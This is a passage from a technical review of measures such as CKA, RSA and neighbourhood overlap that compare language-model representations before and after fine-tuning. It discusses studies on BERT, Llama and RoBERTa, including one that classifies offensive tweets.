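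Cosine similarity between old and new positions can show that points have moved, but not whether they have regrouped. Rotating the points for the four requests about bank accounts and rose bushes by 90 degrees around the centre of their cloud puts every vector, measured from that centre, at a right angle to its old position. The cosine similarity is then 0 for all four, although the distances between the points haven't changed. Shifting the cloud affects the similarities unevenly. After the shift by (10, 5), the request to break into an account has a similarity of 0.51 with its old position and the request to steal a rose bush has 0.99, although both moved equally far. Subtracting each table's average row first removes the effect of the shift but not that of the rotation.

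A high score also doesn't guarantee that a prompt keeps its nearest neighbours. If hidden states have a length of 100, a prompt can move about 6 units and still have a cosine similarity of 0.998. If its nearest neighbours are 5 units away, a move of that size can replace all of them.

### Comparing patterns of similarity

One way around the rotation problem is to measure how similar the prompts are to each other within each table, then compare the two patterns. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, does this with a correlation. For each table, one lists the distances between all N(N−1)/2 pairs of prompts and computes

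RSA = corr(d_X, d_Y)

where d_X and d_Y are the two lists. The correlation often uses only the ranks of the distances. In that case, stretching long distances more than short ones makes no difference as long as their order stays the same. Whether RSA ignores rotation depends on the distance. Euclidean distance is unaffected, but Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures, note that correlating the coordinates of two hidden states gives a result that depends on the axes.

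Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products instead of distances. After subtracting the average row from each table, one computes

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The same number comes from the N by N tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which contain the dot products between all pairs of prompts. If one writes out each of these tables as a single long vector, CKA is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. It lies between 0 and 1, and shifting, rotating or uniformly scaling either cloud leaves it unchanged, so it is exactly 1 for a pure rotation.

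Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA for comparing neural networks and explained why it should ignore rotation but not every linear transformation. A score that also ignores stretching and squeezing along different directions, which the next layer could undo, gives the same value for any two full-rank tables once the hidden states have at least as many dimensions as there are prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, that would rule out any comparison with 4,096 prompts or fewer. CKA also matched corresponding layers of networks trained from different starting weights, which earlier scores failed to do.

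When the four requests regrouped, the gap between harmful and harmless requests grew from 1 to 6, while the gap between subjects stayed at 4. CKA between the two arrangements is 0.46, and RSA with ranked Euclidean distances is 0.5, so both measures clearly detect the change. If the first gap had instead grown from 3.9 to 4.1, every request would still have switched its nearest neighbour from the one on the same subject to the one with the same aim, but CKA would be 0.999.

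### Comparing neighbours, links and groups

Neighbourhood overlap measures the switch directly:

O_k = (1/kN) Σ |N_k(i, X) ∩ N_k(i, Y)|

N_k(i, X) is the set of k prompts nearest to prompt i in table X, and the sum runs over all prompts. With k = 1, the four requests have an overlap of 0 in both versions of the regrouping. With k = 2, the overlap is 1, because each request keeps the same two nearest neighbours in reverse order. Overlap depends only on which prompts are among the k nearest, so it can exaggerate a small change between near ties and miss a large one inside the neighbourhood.

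In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) used this score with k = 10 to compare 24 open models on 2,048 web texts. For a text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared 7 of the 10 neighbours. Layers 10 and 30 of the same Llama model shared none. Two unrelated maps would share k/(N−1) of their neighbours on average. This chance level is 0.5% here, so 7 of 10 is very strong agreement. With only 51 texts, the chance level would be 20%.

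Wolfram and Schein used cosine distance, a common choice, but Klabunde and colleagues point out in their survey that neighbours found this way can change when all the points shift together. After the shift by (10, 5), the request closest in angle to opening an account is stealing a rose bush, which has neither the same subject nor the same aim. If fine-tuning adds one constant vector to every hidden state, a map based on cosine similarity could therefore show the hidden states regrouping when they have only moved together. Subtracting the average from each table prevents this.

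Edge overlap compares the finished networks. If E₁ and E₂ are their sets of links, the score is

J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

or the number of shared links divided by the number of distinct ones. Neighbourhood overlap gives every prompt equal weight, while edge overlap gives more weight to prompts with many links. Some researchers apply this second formula to each prompt's neighbours instead, which makes their numbers lower. Seven shared neighbours out of ten give 0.7 by the first formula and 7/13, or 0.54, by the second.

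The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares groupings, such as the communities in two maps. Let S be the number of pairs of prompts that are together in both groupings, A and B the numbers of pairs that are together in the first and in the second, and T the number of all pairs. Chance alone would give AB/T pairs that are together in both, so

ARI = (S − AB/T) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/T)

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. It does not reflect changes within a group, even if every prompt there has new neighbours. It also falls when an algorithm divides a group more finely. For example, splitting one of two groups of three into a pair and a single prompt lowers it from 1 to 0.71. Louvain and Leiden can introduce such splits from one run to the next, so the ARI between two runs on the same map is a useful baseline for comparing different maps.

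ARI requires each prompt to belong to exactly one group, but nodes in a Mapper graph overlap, so a prompt can belong to several. In *TopoAlign*, Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) compare two Mapper graphs by linking a node in one to a node in the other whenever they share inputs. The links show which clusters stayed whole, split or merged. They apply this method to BERT, an older text model, at two points during fine-tuning, with identical settings for both graphs. The result is more informative than a single score, but someone has to inspect it.

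### Weaknesses of CKA

Studies of fine-tuning report CKA most often, but critics have found several ways it can mislead. Most of these problems arise because its formula squares values, which lets a few large ones outweigh all the others.

Suppose two models each represent a prompt with 4,096 numbers. One number has a standard deviation of 100 and is identical in both models, while the other 4,095 have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated between the models. With enough prompts, their CKA is 100⁴/(100⁴ + 4,095), or more than 0.9999. This is a serious concern for language models because they have outlier dimensions. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the related point that copying a feature can lower CKA without adding or removing any information. If one model's representations vary equally in 16 directions, and a second model has the same representations plus many copies of one direction,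 their CKA falls towards 0.25. With more directions, it can approach zero.

A single prompt can have a similar effect. Suppose 10,000 prompts are spread evenly in 16 dimensions and only one of them moves. If it moves to about 50 times the typical distance from the centre, CKA falls to about 0.6. At 250 times, it falls to about 0.04. Neighbourhood overlap with k = 10 would remain around 0.9998, since the move affects only the prompt itself and the ten or so that had it as a neighbour. Earlier work by Davari and colleagues, summarised in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024), showed that CKA is sensitive to moving a subset of the points, and that one can raise or lower the score without changing what the network does. So the claim in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) that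 a low CKA is "definitive evidence" of a fundamentally altered structure among inputs is too strong.

The opposite error occurs with small samples. For two tables of random numbers, each with N rows and P columns, the approximation that Murphy and colleagues give simplifies to P/(P + N + 1). With 4,096 columns, two completely unrelated clouds would have these scores:

| Prompts | Expected CKA of unrelated clouds |
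| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 |

CKA gives inflated scores for unrelated point clouds because each prompt's dot product with itself is always large. Debiased CKA corrects for these terms and gives about 0 for unrelated clouds. The inflation should be smaller for real hidden states, which vary mostly in far fewer directions than they have dimensions, but it's hard to say by how much without checking.

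Murphy and colleagues tested standard and debiased CKA on image-recognition networks and recordings of human brain activity. When they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images, standard CKA hardly changed. For magnetoencephalography recordings, it was the same for the shuffled and correct orders. Debiased CKA was about 0 for the shuffled data and slightly positive for correctly ordered brain scans. Murphy and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses CKA also report it for random and shuffled data. Shuffling the rows of Y takes little compute and would be just as useful for language models.

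Even a debiased score can respond weakly to the changes that matter here. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives a bound on how far CKA can fall after a small change to the hidden states. The bound's leading term grows with the square of the change, so a change one tenth as large lowers the bound to about a hundredth. *POUR* (2025) proves that mildly uneven stretching barely affects CKA, and presents this as an advantage because it makes the score robust to differences between training runs. The same insensitivity makes a small regrouping after narrow fine-tuning hard to detect, and it is why CKA barely moved in the example where the gap grew from 3.9 to 4.1.

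But CKA can also fall when no prompt has changed neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that stretching distances unevenly while keeping their order can lower CKA and leave neighbourhood overlap intact. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that adding enough irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations also suppresses their CKA.

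A CKA of, say, 0.9 is hard to interpret. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that the numbers have no intuitive meaning. In its experiments on image models, a variant of CKA sometimes gave considerably different results from a functional test that connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and measures how well the combination works. *The System Prompt Illusion* counts a layer as affected when its CKA falls below 0.95, but such thresholds are conventions. A drop in CKA is easier to interpret when compared with the drop caused by a change known to be harmless, such as training with a different random seed.

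### Benchmarks of the measures

The alternatives also have problems, and for an ordinary pair of models there's no known correct answer to check them against. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) addressed this by creating sets of models whose relative similarity they could predict. For example, they trained some on correct labels and some on random ones, or gave some a shortcut in the training data that revealed the answer. Two further tests checked whether differences in representation correlated with differences in accuracy or predictions. *ReSi* applied 24 measures to 14 network designs and seven datasets covering language, images and graphs.

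No measure won everywhere. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. Neighbourhood overlap, calculated with the shared-over-distinct formula, did particularly well on images. The first place for CKA might seem to settle the matter for language models, but the results for individual tests are much less uniform. These are the scores for BERT on film reviews:

| Test | CKA | Neighbourhood overlap |
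| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with differences in accuracy | −0.06 | 0.17 |
| Correlation with differences in predictions | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Telling apart models trained on different shares of random labels | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Telling apart models trained with different shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Telling apart models trained on differently altered text | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Ordering layers by depth | 0.96 | 0.96 |

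A perfect score is 1 in every row. Neighbourhood overlap better detected when models relied on different features, and CKA better detected when they had memorised random labels. Neither measure correlated significantly with differences in accuracy.

The benchmark is limited for the present purpose because its largest language model, SmolLM2, has 1.7 billion parameters, and all tests except the one on depth use only the last hidden layer. It also doesn't test whether a measure can separate movement from regrouping, so CKA's rank is not evidence that it is the right score for separating them.

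Later work has added measures, but none is clearly the best. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which compares several layers at once and uses *ReSi* and a second benchmark, starts by noting that performance is "very task-dependent". *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that CKA and other common scores are poorly suited to highly curved clouds and uses a rank-based measure instead. Measures also differ in how much data they need. On image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA became stable at about 10,000 images, but one that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000. Studies of fine-grained regrouping may likewise need more prompts than studies of overall similarity.

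### Six prompts on medicine and law

The difference between a map's shape and its membership is easiest to follow in a small network. Prompts a, b and c are about medicine, and d, e and f are about law. An intervention changes the links between them as follows:

| | First map | Second map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Links | ab, ac, bc, de, df, ef, cd | ab, ad, bd, ce, cf, ef, bc |
| Best division into two groups | abc and def | abd and cef |
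| Modularity of that division | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| Modularity of the division by subject | 0.357 | −0.082 |

Both maps consist of two triangles joined by one link. In each, the best division separates the triangles, so each group contains 3 of the 7 links and 7 of the 14 link ends. Both maps therefore have a modularity of 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) = 0.357. Because the two networks have the same shape, they also have the same value for every other property that doesn't depend on which prompt is which, such as the number of triangles, the lengths of paths and the number of links per node. Comparing only these numbers would show no change between the maps.

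Many of the prompts' neighbours have changed. Only the links ab, bc and ef appear in both maps, which therefore share 3 of 11 distinct links, an edge overlap of 0.27. That is slightly fewer than the 7 × 7/15 = 3.3 links that two unrelated networks, each with 7 of the 15 possible links, would share on average. The overall figure also doesn't show differences between prompts. Prompt b kept both of its neighbours and gained a third, while d lost all three of its neighbours.

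For the ARI, two pairs, ab and ef, are together in both groupings, so S = 2. Each grouping puts 6 of the 15 pairs together, so chance would give 6 × 6/15 = 2.4. The ARI is (2 − 2.4)/(6 − 2.4) = −0.11. The negative sign doesn't mean much in such a small example. There are ten ways to divide six prompts into two groups of three. One matches the original grouping and scores 1, and the other nine all score −0.11, so the average is 0.

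Edge overlap and the ARI show that the map has regrouped, but finding what the new groups have in common requires labels. Dividing the second map by subject leaves only the links ab, bc and ef inside a group. The medical prompts now have 8 link ends and the legal ones 6, so the modularity is 3/7 − (8/14)² − (6/14)² = −0.082. The map no longer groups prompts by subject. Suppose that a, b and d ask for advice, and c, e and f ask for a definition. The modularity of that division rises from −0.214 in the first map to 0.357 in the second, which would suggest that the map now groups prompts by the kind of answer they request.

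One should choose such labels before looking at the map, because three prompts nearly always have something in common. The labels should also include superficial properties. Wolfram and Schein noticed that many of the neighbours found in both the Llama and Gemma layers were texts ending with a variant of "Follow [someone] on Twitter". In a map based on the last token, a shared ending can easily matter more than a shared subject.

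The table below shows how each measure responds to the main kinds of change. Except where noted, it assumes Euclidean distances and links from each prompt to its k nearest neighbours. "Movement" means shifting, rotating or uniformly scaling the whole cloud. "Change of shape" means a change in distances, density or dimension that leaves each prompt's neighbours the same.

| Measure | Movement | Regrouping | Change of shape |
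| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine similarity of matched hidden states | Falls after a rotation, and after a shift unless one subtracts the averages | Often falls, but looks the same as movement | Often falls |
| Linear CKA | No change | Falls, sometimes very little | Usually falls |
| RSA with ranked distances | No change | Falls | Falls only if the order of distances changes |
| Neighbourhood overlap | No change | Falls if the change crosses the cut-off at k | No change |
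| Edge overlap | No change, but scaling matters with a fixed distance threshold | Falls | No change, but can fall with a fixed distance threshold |
| ARI between communities | No change | Falls if prompts change groups | No change, apart from differences between runs |
| Modularity of the best division | No change | Can stay the same | No change |
| Modularity of a labelled division | No change | Changes if the new groups fit the labels better or worse | No change |
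| Intrinsic dimension | No change | Can stay the same | Changes if the number of independent directions does |

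## The view that fine-tuning leaves most of the map in place

Many researchers expect fine-tuning to leave a model's representations mostly unchanged. In their account, pre-training (the long first stage of training, on general text) builds the semantic structure, and fine-tuning adjusts how the last layers use it. If this is right, a map of the fine-tuned model should have nearly the same neighbours and communities as a map of the base model, at least until the last few layers. The fine-tuned model should also keep the base model's abilities, even where its new behaviour hides them, and a little further training should bring them back.

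### BERT before and after fine-tuning

Much of the early evidence comes from BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that reads a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next token. Its standard version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned it separately on three tasks: MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage) and dependency parsing (identifying which word each word depends on grammatically).

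Researchers tested whether linguistic knowledge survived fine-tuning by training small classifiers, called probes, to predict properties such as parts of speech from BERT's hidden states. Across eight kinds of property, no score fell by more than 3 points out of 100 after fine-tuning. That loss is small, since a BERT with random weights scored 6 to 41 points lower than the pre-trained one.

They then used RSA to compare the similarities among 5,000 tokens from Wikipedia sentences before and after fine-tuning. The layers nearest the input hardly changed. After training on MNLI, even the second-to-last layer had a correlation of 0.84 with the same layer of the base model. The SQuAD model stayed close to the base model through layer 7, after which the similarity dropped steeply. They also froze the lower layers during fine-tuning. Accuracy on MNLI held up as long as the last two layers could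 change, while performance on SQuAD clearly fell when three or fewer could. So the early layers didn't have to change much for the model to learn these tasks.

Dependency parsing was the exception. The model fine-tuned on it diverged from the base model as early as layers 4 and 5, and freezing layers hurt its performance more than on other tasks. This is a bit surprising, because the base model's hidden states already contained most of the relevant grammar. A probe for grammatical dependencies scored 95 before any fine-tuning. Merchant and colleagues hypothesize that building a tree of relations takes more layers than choosing a label. If they're right, the evidence that fine-tuning leaves most of the map in place depends partly on the choice of tasks, since most tasks in this literature require only a single label or a short answer.

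The measured change also depends on the text used. The correlation of 0.84 comes from Wikipedia sentences, which resemble BERT's pre-training data rather than the sentence pairs in MNLI. When Merchant and colleagues used text from the fine-tuning task instead, the changes were still mainly in the top layers but were considerably larger. A map drawn from general text will therefore make fine-tuning seem to change less than a map drawn from text like that in the fine-tuning task.

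In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) grouped hidden states into clusters in which every state has the same label, such as "noun" or "verb". They measured the distance between each pair of clusters and correlated the distances before fine-tuning with those after. In the standard BERT, the correlation stayed above 0.5, even in the higher layers, for all four tasks that allowed the comparison. They call this "surprisingly high" and conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the original arrangement of the clusters.

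That seems generous, because at a correlation of 0.5 the old distances account for only a quarter of the variation in the new ones. The lower layers are better evidence for the view. In those layers, the centres of nearly all the part-of-speech clusters moved a short way in almost the same direction, with interjections and symbols as the main exceptions. A shared shift like this moves the clusters without regrouping them. In the higher layers, the centres moved much farther and in different directions.

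### A wrapper around old abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) make the stronger claim that fine-tuning usually adds a "wrapper", a small transformation on top of an ability that itself hardly changes. They worked mostly with small models and artificial tasks so that they would know what a model had learned before fine-tuning.

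In the main experiment, a model learned to count how often a given letter appears in a string. In one version, that letter was almost always "a". Fine-tuning then taught the model to count "b", using strings in which "b" appeared exactly once more than "a". The model apparently learned to count the a's and add one, because it failed on strings without this pattern. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate (the size of each training step), removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's and damaged its ability to count b's. Probes could also still read the number of a's from its hidden states. At a learning rate ten times higher, the old count was harder to recover in this version of the experiment.

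Jain and colleagues found something similar in models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to avoid plot twists, then trained them on stories with twists again. Before this retraining, one model put twists in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model whose pre-training data had contained none. After 30 steps of retraining, its share was 56%, compared with 31% for the control. Nearly all the percentages in this comparison are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories. The training loss, a measure of prediction error, is firmer evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control models never reached.

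*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) studied entity tracking in larger models, which means keeping track of facts such as which object is in which box. Models fine-tuned on mathematics do this much better than their base model. The study identified the circuit, or subset of model components, that performs this task and found that it is largely the same before and after fine-tuning. The base model's circuit, when run inside the fine-tuned models, outperformed the whole base model. Most of the improvement came from better handling of information about the correct entity's position. According to *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Rosati and colleagues (2024) similarly found that harmful fine-tuning recovers harmful representations a model already had instead of creating new ones.

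These are good reasons to think that abilities survive fine-tuning, but an ability can survive even when fine-tuning changes which inputs are grouped together. When the four requests about bank accounts and rose bushes regrouped, a probe for their subject would have been perfect before and after, because the coordinate for subject never changed. A thin wrapper could plausibly produce such a regrouping. Probes, circuits and quick relearning show that the model still has the information, but not which inputs lie close together.

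### Wrong labels and unfamiliar tasks

Comparing whole layers tests the map more directly. In 2026, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compared models fine-tuned on clean data with models fine-tuned on data containing errors. It tested GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on judging the sentiment of reviews, answering questions about a passage, and translating from English to French. In the noisy data, 20% to 40% of the examples had wrong labels or answers, typing errors or grammatical mistakes. The CKA between the clean and noisy models was very high in the initial layers and generally fell towards the output, though Qwen2 on translation was an exception. Wrong labels had the largest effect of the three kinds of error.

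This result fits the view but doesn't test it directly, because none of the comparisons includes the base model. The early layers of two fine-tuned models could agree because both stayed close to the base model, or because fine-tuning changed both in the same way. The result does show that the errors in the training data mainly affected the later layers.

At least one of the two fine-tuned models must still have moved well away from the base model in the layers where the study reports CKA values of 0.11 to 0.42 under noise. Clean models trained with different random seeds have CKA values of at least 0.89. CKA is a cosine, so a value of 0.11 means that the two models are about 84 degrees apart. At least one of them must then be 42 degrees or more from the base model, which means its CKA with the base model is about 0.75 or less. For a CKA of 0.42, the same reasoning gives 0.84 or less.

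Training on wrong answers is an extreme case, and its results can vary widely with the random seed. With 40% of the sentiment labels flipped, three runs of Llama-2 that differed only in their seed ended with accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, so a curve from a single run is weak evidence. The study also found that hidden states changed even when answers did not. In the last layer of the Qwen2 sentiment model, CKA was 0.26 for reviews whose predicted label had changed under this noise, and only 0.61 for reviews whose label had stayed the same.

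In *SliceFine*, Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why small updates are often enough. They argue that a pre-trained model's hidden states already vary mostly along directions that separate the classes of a typical task, so almost any slice of a weight matrix can make use of them. Their method trains only a narrow slice of each matrix at a time, which can be a single row or column, and freezes the rest. On a set of arithmetic tests, a Llama model trained one row at a time averaged 81.5%, compared with 80.3% for LoRA, which trained about six times as many parameters.

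They also measured how much each layer changed in RoBERTa-base, a model similar to BERT, using slices of one, three, five and seven rows or columns. (They call this width the "rank", but it is not the rank r in LoRA.) The results depended on the task:

| Task | CKA with the model before this training |
| --- | --- |
| Recognising paraphrases (MRPC) | Stayed high, even in the last layer and with wide slices |
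| Recognising duplicate questions (QQP) | Stayed high, even in the last layer and with wide slices |
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | Fell in the upper layers, more so with wider slices |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | Fell in the upper layers, more so with wider slices |

Kowsher and colleagues first trained the model on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, for 100 steps and used the result as the starting point for every comparison. Some of the change that paraphrase training causes may therefore have happened before they began to measure, so their results don't establish that paraphrase tasks leave the map alone and sentiment tasks don't. A safer reading is that the map changes less when the new task resembles what the model has recently learned, and more when training updates a larger part of the model.

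### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The experiments described so far used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model typically writes its own answers and training makes the ones that score well more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of publicly released models before and after each kind of training. The paper defines reinforcement learning broadly enough to include methods such as DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

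Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. When they repeated the reinforcement learning but let only the previously changed weights vary, every weight ended up within 0.0001 of its value from the first run, and test scores were equal or better. They think that changing so few weights may help explain why reinforcement learning seems to preserve a model's earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does.

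How many weights change depends more on the training data than on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers left 91% of the weights unchanged in one model, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the updates are sparse mainly because the model is trained on text to which it already assigns high probability. They also tested two techniques for limiting how much a model changes, and neither made much difference. A model probably needs smaller corrections when the training text is close to what it would have written, and the results for RoBERTa are consistent with this.

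These figures have weaknesses, though, as evidence that the map stays in place. A small fraction of a model's weights can still be a large number of weights. Reinforcement learning turned the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 into DeepSeek-R1-Zero and left 86% of the weights unchanged, but about 94 billion changed. Rounding may also explain some of the apparent stability. The models store weights in bfloat16, a format in which a weight near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006, so a smaller update may not appear in the released model.

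The changes were also spread over nearly all layers, which doesn't fit the idea that fine-tuning mainly adjusts the last ones. Unlike LoRA updates, they weren't confined to a few directions. In the four models for which Mukherjee and colleagues calculated ranks, the average update used more than 99% of the directions that its weight matrix allows. Weights are only indirect evidence about hidden states, since even a sparse update in an early layer can affect every later layer. Testing whether reinforcement learning disturbs the map less would require training the same base model both ways to similar performance and comparing the neighbours of the same prompts.

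### Changes inside a preserved arrangement

The layer-by-layer scores in these studies are poor measures of whether tokens kept the same neighbours. In the RSA comparison of 5,000 tokens, each token is paired with 4,999 others. If its neighbours are the nearest 10, they make up only 0.2% of those pairs. A correlation of 0.84 therefore describes almost entirely how tokens relate to others that are not their neighbours. It's decent evidence that the broad layout survived, but many tokens could have exchanged most of their neighbours without lowering it much, and CKA has the same limitation.

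Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech and then examined how it represented the functions of prepositions, such as whether "in" introduces a place or a time. Part-of-speech tagging gives all prepositions the same label, so it doesn't require distinguishing their functions. In the last layer, all 40 function labels had moved closer to their nearest other label, and the accuracy of a probe for function had fallen from 87.8% to 83.2%. When they fine-tuned BERT on preposition functions instead, all 40 labels moved farther from their nearest other label and accuracy rose to 89.6%.

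The labels remained linearly separable in both cases, so the information was still there. But the model trained on parts of speech is also among the models whose distances between clusters correlated at more than 0.5 with the original distances. The correlation treats all prepositions as a single cluster, so it can't detect changes among them, a limitation Zhou and Srikumar acknowledge. Fine-tuning left the parts of speech roughly in place while moving categories within them closer together when the new task didn't require the model to distinguish them.

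## The view that fine-tuning regroups the map around the task

The opposing view is that fine-tuning changes what makes two inputs neighbours, from sharing words, grammar or meaning to calling for the same answer. Training a model to detect harmful requests, for example, would bring together the requests to break into an account and to steal a rose bush, even though their subjects differ. If this view is right, the communities in the model's map should match the task's labels after fine-tuning but not before.

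### Word clusters in BERT and its relatives

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) tested this on BERT and two similar models, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT, in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*. They fine-tuned each model separately to judge the sentiment of film reviews, recognise hate speech, and judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). They then ran the training sentences through the base and fine-tuned models and sorted the hidden states of the words at each layer into 600 clusters. They counted one cluster as matching another if at least 95% of its words also appeared in the other.

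After sentiment training, many clusters in the lower layers still had a match in the base model, but the share fell with depth to almost zero in the last layers. Clusters that matched a part of speech also largely disappeared from the higher layers, and made up fewer than 5% of the clusters in BERT's final layers. When Durrani and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech instead, more than 80% matched one, compared with at most 23% in any layer of the base model.

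In the sentiment and hate-speech models, new clusters formed around the labels. Durrani and colleagues counted a cluster as positive if at least 95% of its words came from positive reviews, and used the same threshold for negative clusters. The base models had no such clusters at any layer, while the fine-tuned models had many in their final layers. This is good evidence of regrouping, because the same words and the same rule gave a different result before and after training. The evidence would be stronger with new sentences, since the fine-tuned models had already seen these with their labels.

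The loss of old clusters is harder to interpret. Even in the vectors that enter the first layer, only 52% of clusters matched in BERT and 38% in ALBERT. Fine-tuning usually changes the lowest part of a model very little, so the matching rule probably misses many clusters that are nearly the same. The decline from layer to layer is therefore more informative than the percentage at any one layer.

These results are consistent with Merchant and colleagues' finding that probes for grammar did nearly as well after fine-tuning as before. Fine-tuning can leave the grammatical differences in place and make the difference in sentiment much larger, which changes the clusters.

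ALBERT changed the most. After sentiment training, the share of its clusters that matched a category of meaning, such as months of the year, fell from 27.3% to 5.3% across all layers, while BERT's fell from 23.5% to 17.0%. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so fine-tuning can't change its last layers without also changing the early ones. How much of the original map fine-tuning preserves may depend on the model's design as well as the task.

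### From task clusters to adversarial inputs

If a model groups words by the label of the sentences they came from, a single word may be enough to determine its answer, regardless of the rest of the sentence. Anyone who knows the clusters can then identify these words. Durrani and colleagues used the clusters to create adversarial examples, which changed the prediction of BERT's sentiment model in 41% to 45% of cases. The highest rate was 91.5%, for non-toxic sentences that ALBERT's hate-speech model then classified as toxic.

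That highest figure probably overstates the vulnerability. The toxic clusters include slurs, and a sentence with a slur is arguably toxic, so some of the changed predictions may be correct. This would also explain why the examples never made ALBERT classify a toxic sentence as non-toxic, and made BERT do so in only 7% to 11% of cases.

The sentiment results are better evidence, because one positive word shouldn't turn a bad review into a good one. ALBERT, whose clusters had changed most, was also the easiest to mislead, at rates of 69% to 77%. But three models are too few to establish a link between regrouping and vulnerability, and ALBERT's sharing of weights between layers could cause both. It would be useful to test strongly positive and negative words from an ordinary dictionary too. If they changed predictions just as often, the clusters would add little to what one could guess without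 looking inside the model.

### Tweets that divide annotators

Rair and colleagues used Mapper, which links small clusters that share inputs, to study how a fine-tuned model represents ambiguous text. Their dataset, MD-Offense, contains 10,753 English tweets about COVID-19, the 2020 US election and racial justice. Five annotators judged whether each tweet was offensive, and the majority decided its label. Rair and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on these labels, then drew separate Mapper graphs of the last layer for test tweets on which five, four or three annotators agreed.

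A component of a Mapper graph is a set of nodes connected to each other by links, directly or through other nodes. A component counts as pure here if at least 90% of its tweets have the same label, which can be either the model's prediction or the annotators' majority label. These are the results after fine-tuning, with purity averaged over six ways of slicing the cloud:

| Annotators who agreed | Test tweets | Accuracy | Components pure by prediction | Components pure by annotators' label |
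| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 5 | 1,292 | 95.4% | 99.5% | 81.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 909 | 82.2% | 98.0% | 54.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 856 | 61.5% | 98.0% | 31.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the graph of tweets on which all annotators agreed was fragmented, and its clusters mixed offensive and harmless tweets. Fine-tuning made components purer in label at every level of agreement, though the improvement was smallest where annotators disagreed most. Linked nodes also became more likely to have the same majority label. But each class remained spread over several disconnected regions.

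Rair and colleagues point out only one region in their graph where predictions change gradually from one class to the other. Elsewhere, the model puts the most ambiguous tweets in areas where it gives almost everything the same label. One tweet accused the governor of Florida of trying to kill people. Three of the five annotators called it offensive, but the model classified it as not offensive with 96.4% confidence. When annotators split three to two, a randomly chosen annotator agrees with the majority only 60% of the time, so a confidence near 60% would be more appropriate. The model's accuracy on these tweets is 61.5%, not much better than the 54.9% it would get by always answering "not offensive".

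The training data probably contributed to this. A tweet with a three-to-two vote received the same kind of label as one with a unanimous vote, so training didn't reward the model for representing disagreement. Training on the share of annotators who found each tweet offensive might produce the missing middle region, and would be fairly simple to test.

The 98% figure is less remarkable than it seems. The classifier predicts from the same hidden states that the graph groups together, so tweets with very similar hidden states will nearly always get the same prediction. The clustering step also discards outliers. When the slices ran along the line between the average offensive tweet and the average harmless one, it discarded 27% of the tweets on which four annotators agreed, up from about 10% before fine-tuning. Rair and colleagues think tweets near the boundary between the classes are more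 likely to be discarded. Leaving them out would make the remaining components look purer.

Very pure components also aren't typical of all models. For the most ambiguous tweets, only 59% of components were pure by prediction in BERT-Base and 63% in DistilBERT. Yet BERT-Base's accuracy was 60.7% on those tweets and 93.4% on the clearest, nearly as high as RoBERTa-Large's. So a model seems able to do this task nearly as well without dividing its map so cleanly.

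### Regrouping during training

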